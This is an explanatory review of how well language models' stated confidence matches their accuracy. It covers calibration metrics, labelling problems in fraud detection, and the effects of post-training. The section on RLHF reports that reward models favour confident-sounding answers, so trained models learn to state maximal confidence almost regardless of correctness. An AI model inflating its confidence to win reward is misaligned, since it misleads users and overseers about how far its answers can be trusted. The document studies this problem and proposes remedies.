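# How well language models' stated confidence matches reality, from trivia to judgments about fraud

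## What a stated probability claims and how it is checked

Suppose an accountant gives a language model a set of supplier invoices, asks whether they show fraud, and then asks how sure it is. The model writes "yes, 90 percent". That number is the model's stated confidence, the probability it writes when asked how sure it is. Many papers call this verbalized confidence. Any chat model will give such a number on request, and a company could pick a cutoff and investigate every case where the number is at or above it. Whether that would be wise depends on calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies.

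One case cannot show whether the 90 percent was right. The invoices either show fraud or they do not, and a wrong "yes" is exactly what a sound 90 percent should produce one time in ten. The number becomes testable only in a group. Take every case in which the model stated 90 percent, find out which answers were right, and the share should come to about nine in ten. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave machine learning its most widely used definition, with the example of 100 predictions at 0.8, of which 80 should turn out right. In symbols, with $\hat{Y}$ for the model's answer, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence:

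$$P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}=p)=p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

The probability here is the probability that the answer is correct, so "no, 90 percent" means a 10 percent probability of fraud. Calibration depends on the population of cases, and a model might be calibrated on one company's invoices but badly off on another's, where fraud is rarer. Calibration alone also reveals little about whether any individual answer is right. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, a model that always states 0.7 and is right 70 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, although nobody could tell from its numbers which answers to trust. They also reviewed the public documentation of nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

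### Stated confidence and token probability

A model's confidence can also mean the probability that the network assigns to its answer. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step the network assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token. Anyone with access to these token probabilities can look up the probability of the word "yes". For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$, researchers multiply the token probabilities and often take the $T$-th root, $p(y \mid x)^{1/T}$, so that long answers do not score lower merely for being long.

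Token probability measures something slightly different from belief in a claim. If the model writes that the March invoices repeat the February ones under new numbers, dozens of other sentences would have made the same claim, and the model spreads its probability over all of them. Each wording can then have a low probability even when the model hardly doubts the claim. A one-word answer mostly avoids this problem, but its token probability also depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026) measured this effect in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, using five small open models and four question sets. They kept each model's answers fixed and changed only the preceding text. The average token probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this change clearly reversed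 whether stated confidence or token probability was better calibrated. A report of a model's token probability for an answer therefore needs to specify the text that came before it.

A model's stated confidence seems to be more than its token probability put into words. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mostly on Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. They took the network's internal activity at the line break just after the answer in a low-confidence case and copied it into a high-confidence case. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. Copying in the other direction raised it. The activity at that position also accounted for much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not explain. The model seems to assess its answer as it finishes writing it, then use that assessment when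 asked for a number. Stated confidence is therefore worth studying separately from token probability, but these results do not show that it is calibrated.

Both numbers also depend on which model the accountant uses. A base model has learned only to predict text, so it continues "Confidence:" with whatever number plausibly comes next. Companies turn base models into assistants through post-training, which includes all later stages of training, from example requests and responses to reinforcement learning. Post-training can change how well either number matches accuracy. Nearly everyone who asks a chatbot how sure it is gets the number from a post-trained model.

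Training a model to state its confidence in words goes back to *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022). Lin and colleagues used OpenAI's base model GPT-3 and elementary arithmetic, at which GPT-3 was so much worse than people that it could not do well by imitating how sure a person would sound. They divided the questions into narrow types, had GPT-3 answer 100 of each, and used the share it got right as the confidence label for that type in the training data. If GPT-3 got 30 percent of one type of subtraction right, they labeled every one of its answers to that type with a confidence of 30 percent. They acknowledged that the labels were crude, since an easy product like 10 × 10 could get a low confidence because most two-digit multiplications were hard for GPT-3.

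Lin and colleagues trained a model to state its confidence on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, then tested it on other kinds of questions. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime below 208, the stated confidence had a mean squared error of 22.0 (in percentage terms, lower being better), against 37.4 for the token probability of the answer and 34.1 for a constant chosen on the training set. On multiplication and division, the stated confidence did worse than token probability, 15.5 against 10.4, and about as well as the constant, which scored 15.3. These results are decent evidence that a model can learn to report its own error rate and apply some of that skill to new questions, but weaker evidence that its stated confidence is more accurate than the alternatives. Lin and colleagues wanted this skill for questions nobody can answer yet, such as economic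 forecasts and open problems in science, but their training targets all came from arithmetic with known answers.

### ECE, the Brier score and AUROC

The usual checks of stated confidence need two numbers for each judgment $i$: the confidence $p_i$, and a label $y_i$ that is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. For example, suppose a model makes 100 judgments. It states 95 percent confidence for 60 of them and gets 48 right. It states 80 percent for the other 40 and gets 28 right.

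The simplest check is a reliability diagram, which groups judgments into bins of similar confidence and plots the share that were right in each bin against the bin's average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The two points here, 80 percent right at 95 percent confidence and 70 percent right at 80 percent confidence, are both below the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence. The diagram does not show how many judgments each point represents.

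Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the picture into one number. It takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$ and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size, over all $n$ judgments:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The gaps are 0.15 and 0.10, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13. Overconfidence, which is average confidence minus overall accuracy, is also 0.89 − 0.76 = 0.13. The two figures are equal because confidence was too high in both bins. If it had been too high in one bin and too low in the other, the gaps would have partly cancelled in the overconfidence figure but not in ECE.

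With only 100 judgments, the gap in the lower bin could be chance. A model that was right 80 percent of the time would still get 28 or fewer out of 40 about 9 percent of the time. But a model that was right 95 percent of the time would make 12 or more errors out of 60 less than once in 10,000 tries. The value of ECE also depends on the choice of bins, though in Kim and Kang's comparison, other ways of estimating it changed the difference between stated and token scores by at most 0.027.

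The Brier score, which the statistician Glenn Brier proposed for probability forecasts in 1950, needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and label, the same error measure that Lin and colleagues used:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

In the upper group, each of the 48 right answers adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the total, and each of the 12 wrong ones adds 0.95² = 0.9025. In the lower group, each of the 28 right answers adds 0.04, and each of the 12 wrong ones adds 0.64. The total is 19.75, almost all of it from the 24 errors, and dividing by the 100 answers gives 0.1975.

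AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) ignores the size of the numbers and looks only at their order. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half:

$$\text{AUROC}=P(p^{+}>p^{-})+\tfrac{1}{2}P(p^{+}=p^{-})$$

Here $p^{+}$ is the confidence of the right answer and $p^{-}$ that of the wrong one. With 76 right answers and 24 wrong ones, there are 1,824 pairs. In 48 × 12 = 576 pairs, the right answer had 95 percent confidence and the wrong one 80. In 28 × 12 = 336 pairs, the reverse was true. The remaining 912 pairs are ties, which count half. AUROC is therefore (576 + 456) / 1,824, or about 0.57, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

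It helps to keep the 76 right and 24 wrong answers and change only the numbers the model attaches to them.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for 60 judgments (48 right), 80% for 40 (28 right) | 0.13 | 0.1975 | 0.57 |
| 80% for the same 60, 70% for the same 40 | 0 | 0.1800 | 0.57 |
| 76% for all 100 | 0 | 0.1824 | 0.50 |
| 95% for all 76 right answers, 80% for all 24 wrong ones | 0.23 | 0.1555 | 1.00 |

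Lowering the two figures to 80 and 70 percent fully fixes the calibration but leaves the ranking unchanged. Stating 76 percent every time also brings ECE to zero, but it doesn't tell the accountant which cases to look at first. The last row has the worst ECE in the table, yet an accountant who acted only on answers at 95 percent would make no mistakes. The last row has the best Brier score because that score depends on both calibration and ranking. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets its best average score by stating the true probabilities. A model that can tell the cases apart therefore gains nothing by stating its overall accuracy every time.

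AUROC and ECE can also diverge in real models. In Kim and Kang's tests, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702 and an average ECE of 0.433. Kumaran and colleagues' Gemma model had nearly the same AUROC, 0.71, but an ECE of 0.12. The questions only partly overlapped, so these results don't rank the models, but someone who saw only the AUROC would have thought them equally trustworthy. Poor calibration is tolerable for a user who wants to sort cases for review, but not for one who wants to weigh "90 percent" against the harm of a false accusation.

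### What settles a judgment

To check a model's stated confidence, we need a label from another source that marks its answer as right or wrong. These labels are much harder to get for some judgments than for others.

Exam and trivia questions have answer keys written beforehand, so every answer can be labeled right or wrong and the definition of calibration applies without change. Grading still involves some choices. Kim and Kang accept an answer if it contains the reference answer or is contained in it, and they found that such choices sometimes changed which confidence score looked better. Researchers can fix this minor problem by stating their grading rule.

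A forecast has no answer key when it is made, but later events provide the answer. By July, for example, we can check whether a company restated its accounts before July. The same definition again applies, as long as the question is worded precisely enough for everyone to agree on the outcome. The main drawback is having to wait for the answer.

Stated confidence is harder to check when the question is a matter of opinion. Whether a product description is misleading or an essay is persuasive may have no standard beyond what people say about it. When raters disagree, "90 percent sure" could refer to the majority's verdict or to the share of people who would agree. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) showed in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that these two readings conflict. They imagined a perfect predictor that states the exact split among 100 raters, such as 60 percent for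 a label that 60 of them choose. Scored against the majority, this predictor is always right, but its confidence is lower than its accuracy. On their data its ECE was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary trained classifier. They proposed comparing the stated probabilities with the raters' split on each item instead. The ambiguity also affects results for current models. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), a study of educational grading, Claude Haiku had an ECE of 0.051 where the human annotators were unanimous and 0.209 where they split two to one. Some of that rise probably comes more from the label than from the model.

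Whether a company committed fraud is a matter of fact, but the people who know have reason to hide it. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen, which brought suspicion on all its former clients, to measure how much fraud stays hidden. By comparing how often misconduct came to light at those firms and at others, the paper estimates that about one third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 0.45. The extra scrutiny may have missed some frauds, so the true share may be lower. Even the detected cases are not confirmed frauds in the legal sense, which requires misrepresentation, materiality and intent. Only a court can establish intent, and the cases in the data were settled before a verdict.

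Suppose the invoice model is perfectly calibrated, but only one fraud in three is detected. Of 100 cases given a "yes" with 90 percent confidence, 90 are frauds, but only about 30 will be confirmed. An auditor who counts the rest as clean will conclude that the model is wildly overconfident. Bourazas, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Tax Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes*, a study of Greek tax audits. They treat a confirmed fraud as reliable and a firm without one as unknown. If a fraction $\eta$ of frauds escapes detection and a case has probability $p$ of being fraudulent, the probability of a confirmed fraud is $(1-\eta)p$. When $\eta$ is the same for every case, all the probabilities shrink by the same factor, which preserves their ranking but not their calibration. Correcting for this requires knowing $\eta$, which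 is hard to estimate from the data. In one constructed example, the true value was one third, but the estimate was 0.230, close to the 0.238 they had assumed at the start. Clever frauds may also escape more often than clumsy ones, in which case $\eta$ is not constant and the ranking suffers too.

Leaving out the unresolved cases does not help much either, because somebody chose which cases to check. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) named this problem and used bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge released that defendant. Medical statisticians have known a closely related problem since the 1980s as verification bias, which arises when only some patients receive the definitive test (*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, 2026). *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin,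 Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) simulated the effect on a model built to be perfectly calibrated. In one scenario, every positive case got a label but only half the negative ones did. Among cases the model rated 50 percent likely to be positive, two thirds of the labeled ones would then be positive, and the model would look underconfident. If every negative case but only half the positive ones were labeled, the share would be one third and the same model would look overconfident.

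In a simulation, Corbin and colleagues knew each case's chance of being checked, so they could correct the distortion by weighting each labeled case by the inverse of that chance. For real hospitals, they suggested adding randomness to the decision to check a case, so that the chance is known there too. The equivalent for invoices would be to audit a random sample regardless of the model's output, though even a careful audit can miss a well-made forgery.

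Some checks don't require labels. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for contradictory answers. In one case, an AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's record. The accountant could ask separately for the probability that the invoices show fraud and the probability that they don't. If the two don't add up to 100 percent, at least one is wrong. Passing this check proves very little, since a model that answers 50 percent to both questions for every set of invoices will always pass.

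## Six open models before and after post-training

Language models can be well calibrated before they are trained as assistants, at least in their token probabilities. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic's base models, the largest with 52 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on multiple-choice questions. They labeled the answer options with letters and recorded the probability the model assigned to each letter as the next token. The largest model's probabilities closely matched how often the answers were correct, even on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and LogiQA, whose logic questions are hard for language models.

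The letters mattered because they made each option a single token. Calibration also improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt. But when Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got much worse, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. Good calibration in the standard format therefore shows that a model can weigh concrete options against each other, but it is weaker evidence that the model can judge a single claim, such as "these invoices show fraud".

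To test single claims, the researchers showed the models a question with a proposed answer and measured the probability of the reply "True", or P(True). When the proposed answers came from existing tests, the largest model was well calibrated except near 0 and 100 percent, where it was overconfident. When the model had written the answers itself, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50 percent, unless the prompt included worked examples.

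They also made a quick check of a model that had gone through RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), in which a reward model trained on people's preferences scores the answers. Its token probabilities looked very badly calibrated, but a change of temperature largely fixed them. Temperature is a setting in the last step of the computation, where the network converts a raw score $z_i$ for each candidate token into a probability:

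$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The default, $T=1$, leaves the scores unchanged. A higher $T$ shrinks the differences between them, which makes the probabilities more even. If a model gives one option 97 percent and three others 1 percent each, raising $T$ to 2.5 changes these to about 68 percent and 11 percent each. The options stay in the same order, so the model's answer doesn't change.

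The same temperature, 2.5, worked on three different tests. RLHF had apparently exaggerated the differences between scores by a similar factor on each test, but preserved the information about which answers were doubtful. Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that no temperature could repair. Adjusting the temperature also requires the token probabilities, which a user who sees only "90 percent" in a chat window does not have.

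OpenAI saw the same contrast in GPT-4, released in 2023. On part of MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions from 57 subjects, the model's token probabilities had an ECE of 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after.

That second figure looks small partly because OpenAI counted the probabilities of all four options. ECE can also be computed from only the option with the highest probability, and *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports both versions because the top-answer figure doesn't measure calibration on the other options. Suppose a model always puts 100 percent on one of four options and is right 60 percent of the time. Its ECE on top answers is 0.40. When all options count, the top answers are only a quarter of the cases, so their gap of 0.40 adds 0.10. The other options make up three quarters of the cases. They get 0 percent but are right about 13 percent of the time,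 which adds another 0.10 and brings the ECE to 0.20. Kadavath and colleagues used only top answers, so their figures and GPT-4's aren't directly comparable.

### Separating the training from the chat format

After post-training, a model usually receives conversations in a chat template, which uses special markers to separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Earlier studies had tested assistant models only in this format, so the format itself might have caused the poor calibration. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated the effect of post-training from that of the chat format. They took six open models whose developers had released both the base version and the post-trained one, which they call instruction-tuned. They used a smaller and a larger model from each of three families, Meta's Llama, Alibaba's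 Qwen and Google's Gemma. They gave MMLU questions to the base version, to the tuned version with the same plain prompt, and to the tuned version in its chat format. Each time, they looked up the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D.

| Model (billions of parameters) | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned in chat | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain prompt | ECE, tuned in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
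| Llama 3.1 (8) | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 (70) | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 (4) | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 (30) | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 (4) | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 (27) | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

After post-training, accuracy rose in all six models, but so did ECE. Tuning alone raised ECE by 0.131 on average and the chat format added 0.027, so tuning accounted for about five sixths of the increase. The effect varied widely, and Llama 3.1 70B remained usable while Gemma 3 4B ended up with an ECE of 0.42 and an error rate of 42 percent. ECE matches the error rate when a model puts nearly all its probability on the letter it picks, whether or not that letter is right.

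But they coincide only if the ECE covers top answers, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe their scores as covering all four options. The Brier scores are further evidence that the token figures are for top answers. If every option counted, Gemma 3 4B's Brier score could not exceed about 0.36 at its accuracy, because the four probabilities add up to at most 1, but the published score is 0.42. This doesn't affect the comparison of base and tuned models within the table, but it matters for comparisons with the rest of the study, where the figures clearly cover every option.

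The table also can't show which part of post-training worsened calibration, since each tuned model had gone through several stages. The damage may not be permanent. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning, and trained copies of it further in different ways on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, restored good calibration. More reinforcement learning raised accuracy, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy but didn't fix the underlying problem. The training data covered the same seven benchmarks as the tests, so this is evidence that developers can restore calibration on familiar tasks, but much weaker evidence about new ones. The next section looks at how reinforcement learning comes to reward high confidence.

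### The base models' stated percentages were poor too

The results so far concern token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the same models directly how sure they were. For each question, they presented each of the four options in turn as the answer and asked how confident the model was in it. They used three measures: P(True), a percentage from 0 to 100, and a choice of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to equally spaced numbers.

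Exactly one option in four is right, so a model that states 25 percent for every option has an ECE of 0, and one that always states 100 percent has an ECE of 0.75. The averages over the six models were as follows.

| Version and format | P(True) | Stated percentage | Stated phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Tuned, plain prompt | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Tuned in chat, answer in the assistant's turn | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
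| Tuned in chat, answer in the user's turn | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.24 |

The first row suggests that models' stated confidence was poorly calibrated even before post-training, although the history of GPT-4 could be read to mean that chatbots once had well-calibrated stated confidence and lost it. The base models' stated percentages had ECEs from 0.17 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.52 for Gemma 3 27B. On the same options, P(True), which is a token probability, had ECEs between 0.02 and 0.19. The base models' good calibration was in their token probabilities, and post-training mainly damaged that. The stated percentages also got worse, by slightly more than P(True) in absolute terms, but they were poorly calibrated to begin with. After tuning, Gemma 3 4B's percentages had an ECE of 0.71, close to the score for stating 100 percent every time.

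I̶t is possible that these figures make the base models look worse than they are.

The researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to candidate percentages, rather than letting it write a number. They subtracted what each percentage would have got without the question, to correct for a bias toward short labels. The result can differ from the percentage the model would write for a user. Base models also have no training in answering a request for a percentage. In Kim and Kang's tests, the base version of one model, Ministral 3 8B, gave a readable answer and probability for only 12 percent of the questions. A base model's poor percentages may therefore partly reflect a poor grasp of the task.

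### Higher confidence in an answer labeled as its own

The last two rows of the table differ in who appears to have given the answer. Kadavath and colleagues had pointed out that a language model normally cannot distinguish its own text from text that someone else supplied. A chat template makes this possible, since everything in the assistant's turn is supposedly the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's, then asked the models for their confidence in it.

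The models stated percentages 18 points higher on average when the answer was in the assistant's turn than when it was in the user's. The difference was only 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B but 35 points for Qwen3 30B. With phrases instead of percentages, the average difference was 27 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also stated higher percentages, by 11 points, and its ECE was 0.087 higher. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, would instead have raised confidence in the user's answers.

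Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as a sign that it was confident. In ordinary use this inference is fairly sensible, because an answer the model chose is right much more often than a random option. It was unreliable in this experiment because the researchers had written all four options into the assistant's turn themselves, and three of them were wrong. The design therefore probably exaggerates how much the effect harms calibration, but it doesn't account for all of the harm. On questions without listed options, including TruthfulQA, school mathematics problems and an open-ended version of MMLU, the percentages were still 8 to 17 points higher on average for answers in the assistant's turn, and ECE was 0.06 to 0.15 higher.

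The wording of the prompts may also have contributed. In the assistant version, the question was how confident the model was that "your answer" was correct, and in the user version that "the answer" was. Kim and Kang came closer to testing content alone by always putting the supplied answers in the assistant's turn, with no hint about who had written them. On questions a model had got wrong, it stated 4.4 points more confidence in its own wrong answer than in another model's. That difference is small compared with 18 points, although the models and questions were not the same. Most of the own-answer effect seems to come from the label on the answer, and only a little from the model's preference for what it would have written.

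The effect suggests an easy remedy, which is to paste the model's answer into a user message and ask how likely it is to be correct. The accountant could do this by opening a new conversation and presenting the fraud finding as somebody else's. In the six models, this remedy lowered the average ECE of stated percentages from 0.61 to 0.43, close to the base models' 0.39. For phrases, the average ECE was 0.24, better than the base models' 0.34.

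But lowering every confidence score would also reduce both ECE and the Brier score in models this overconfident. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report no AUROC, so it isn't clear whether the remedy helps anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. The scores also remain incoherent. Exactly one of the four options is right, so confidence in them should add up to 100 percent. Depending on the method, the average total was 198 to 315 percent with the answers in the assistant's turn and 135 to 243 percent with them in the user's.

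### Whether stated confidence beats token probability

If post-training worsens the calibration of token probabilities, users could perhaps ask the model how confident it is instead. The widely cited *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) first confirmed with Llama 2 70B that RLHF generally has this effect. It then found that in five assistant models, stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the models' own probabilities. The questions came from TriviaQA (general trivia), SciQ (school science) and TruthfulQA, all asked without answer options. Each cell below gives the ECE of the model's own probability, then the ECE of the percentage it stated with a single guess.

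| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140, 0.068 | 0.256, 0.234 | 0.451, 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078, 0.024 | 0.219, 0.201 | 0.445, 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074, 0.049 | 0.216, 0.265 | 0.432, 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089, 0.072 | 0.181, 0.204 | 0.409, 0.345 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.151, 0.071 | 0.266, 0.196 | 0.405, 0.386 |

Stated confidence did better in 12 of the 15 comparisons, but TriviaQA was the only dataset where it ever cut ECE by half. A different prompt, which asked for four guesses with a probability for each, produced larger gains, lowering GPT-4's ECE to 0.056 on SciQ and 0.198 on TruthfulQA. Stated confidence had a less clear advantage for ranking answers. Tian and colleagues measured how accurate a model would be if it answered only the questions it was most confident about. By that measure, stated confidence did clearly worse than the model's own probability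 for Claude 1 and Llama 2 on both TriviaQA and SciQ.

Most of the companies did not make token probabilities available, so Tian and colleagues estimated the "own probability" in this comparison by asking each question ten times and counting how often the most common answer came up. They treated different wordings of one answer as the same, so the count covers all the wordings, which a single token probability does not. However, the two Claude models' default settings excluded unlikely tokens from the sampling, which makes the answers agree more often and so makes the models look more certain than they are. The result is good evidence that, at least for short factual questions, a user of a large 2023 chatbot did better to ask for a percentage than to count repeated answers, but it is only indirect evidence about token probabilities.

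Two studies from 2026 measured token probabilities directly in smaller open models and reached less favorable conclusions. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested five assistant models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. The models got only 16 to 29 percent right, yet their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. Stated confidence had a higher ECE than token probability in every model, including when the request for confidence was worded differently. The difference was smallest for Gemma 3 4B (0.783 for stated confidence and 0.497 for token probability) and largest for Mistral 7B (0.707 and 0.125). On four easier tests, however, stated confidence often did as well as token probability or better.

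Karmakar and Chatterjee also found that the ECE of token probability depends heavily on how that probability is calculated. The raw probability of the letter B might be tiny because the model is likely to begin its answer with a word such as "The". Dividing it by the total probability of all valid labels removes that problem. Across 125 combinations of model, test and prompt, the choice between the two methods changed ECE by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme case, Mistral 7B had an ECE of 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 after the division. A difference that large could determine whether stated confidence appears better calibrated than token probability.

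Kim and Kang's comparison is the closest to a retest of the 2023 claim, since they used Tian and colleagues' confidence prompt and the same three question sets, plus part of MMLU. Stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.433, worse than the average of about 0.31 for token probability. The average for token probability was almost the same whether they read it after a bare question or after the prompt that had produced the answer. However, the token probabilities were too low in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set after the bare question, and too high in all 20 after the original prompt.

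The prompt determined which signal ranked answers better on average. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, while token probability had 0.757 with the original prompt and 0.568 with a bare question. Most of this difference came from telling the model to give only a short answer. Without that instruction, a chat model will probably begin with a full sentence, which lowers the probability of the bare answer. The problem mostly disappeared when the models chose from lettered options and replied with a letter, and the prompt then never changed which signal ranked answers better. This makes the letter probabilities in the six-model comparison more trustworthy than token probabilities for free text.

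These results don't support a general rule that stated confidence is better after RLHF. Tian and colleagues studied mostly large commercial models, while the two later studies tested mostly small ones, which may explain part of the disagreement. Even within the 2023 results, Claude 1 was noticeably worse than GPT-4 at stating its confidence. There is little public evidence either way for the strongest current models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that standard training will keep damaging calibration until developers measure it.

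A user who can read token probabilities should test both signals on cases like their own, with the prompt they plan to use. An accountant could test them on invoices where the truth is known, asking a yes-or-no question so that the answer is a single token. The signal that does better may still be unreliable. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4's stated percentage did better than its sampled agreement but still had an ECE of 0.350.

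## How training comes to reward high confidence

The comparison of six open models could not separate the effects of the stages of post-training, which have different targets. Instruction tuning raises the probability of example responses, RLHF raises a reward model's scores, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) raises the share of final answers that pass an automatic check. None of these targets contains a term for calibration, so confidence can rise faster than accuracy at any stage.

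### Instruction tuning on a small set of examples

In instruction tuning, developers train a model on requests $x$ paired with example responses $y$ to lower the loss $-\log p(y \mid x)$. Base models are trained with the same loss, which is a proper scoring rule as long as the text is new to the model. Instruction datasets are much smaller, and developers often train on them several times, so the model can memorize the responses. The loss then keeps falling until the model gives those responses a probability of 1. This certainty is harmless on the training examples, but some of it can carry over to questions the model gets wrong.

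In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023), Zhu, Xu and colleagues found this pattern in LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta. They trained it for three passes over one of two datasets: Alpaca, whose instructions and responses came from an OpenAI model, or a collection of conversations written by volunteers. They then measured the ECE of its token probabilities on ordinary text, facts from Wikipedia and MMLU. Calibration generally got worse with more passes, and Alpaca did more harm than the volunteers' conversations, which improved calibration on MMLU during the first pass but made it worse in later ones. Zhu and colleagues think varied examples do less damage, but admit this is mostly intuition. LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, avoided most of the damage.

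Further training the Alpaca-trained model with RLHF hardly changed its ECE. This suggests that instruction tuning causes the overconfidence and RLHF adds little to it.

### Reward models that give confident answers higher scores

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, attributed overconfidence to RLHF instead. They measured stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 10 in two pairs of open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the versions without RLHF used a fairly wide range of numbers, while the versions with it mostly used the top of the scale.

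To find out why, the researchers tested the reward models. They took a public dataset in which each request has a better and a worse response, and added a line with a random confidence score to each response. In one test, a reward model rated the same response twice, once with a confidence score from 7 to 10 and once with a score from 0 to 3. The high-confidence version usually got the higher reward, whether the response was the better or the worse of its pair. In another test, the worse response got the high confidence score and the better one the low score. The reward models then preferred the worse response much more often than they had without confidence scores. A language model trained on such rewards can therefore increase its reward by stating a confidence of 10 in every response.

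Leng and colleagues tried two remedies, both based on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. The first, PPO-M, corrects the reward model by training it further on responses with random confidence scores, so that it would reward high confidence in better responses and low confidence in worse ones.

Their other method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and corrects its output. It removes the confidence line, gets a score $\hat{r}$ for the bare response, and compares this with a running average $\bar{r}$ of recent scores. With the stated confidence $s$ rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the reward becomes

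$$r=\hat{r}+2\,(\hat{r}-\bar{r})(s-0.5)$$

A stated confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 to the reward of a response that scores one point above average, and subtracts 0.8 from the reward of a response that scores one point below. Neither method needs an answer key, because both use the reward model's quality score as a stand-in for correctness.

The table gives the ECE of stated confidence for Llama 3 8B when it answered without writing out its reasoning. The middle column shows a control in which a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score but the reward model was still the biased one.

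| Test | Before RLHF | Ordinary PPO | PPO with confidence prompts | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.803 |
| SciQ | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 0.399 | 0.349 |
| Object counting | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.479 | 0.441 |
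| Professional subjects from MMLU | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 | 0.385 | 0.332 |

In the control, ECE was within 0.012 of the error rate on every test, so the model was apparently stating 10 out of 10 nearly every time. Both remedies did better on all six tests, with average accuracy within one percentage point of the control's. But AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.61, so stated confidence still did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. One possible reason is that PPO-C's adjustment is linear in $s$. The expected reward is therefore highest at 1 when the expected score is above average and at 0 when it is below, never at an intermediate value such as 0.7.

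Ordinary PPO lowered ECE on four of the six tests in this table, although Leng and colleagues describe its overall effect as harmful. Accuracy rose by more than ECE fell on each of those four, so stated confidence probably did not fall. For Mistral 7B, the other model they trained, ordinary PPO changed ECE by at most 0.014 on the first three tests.

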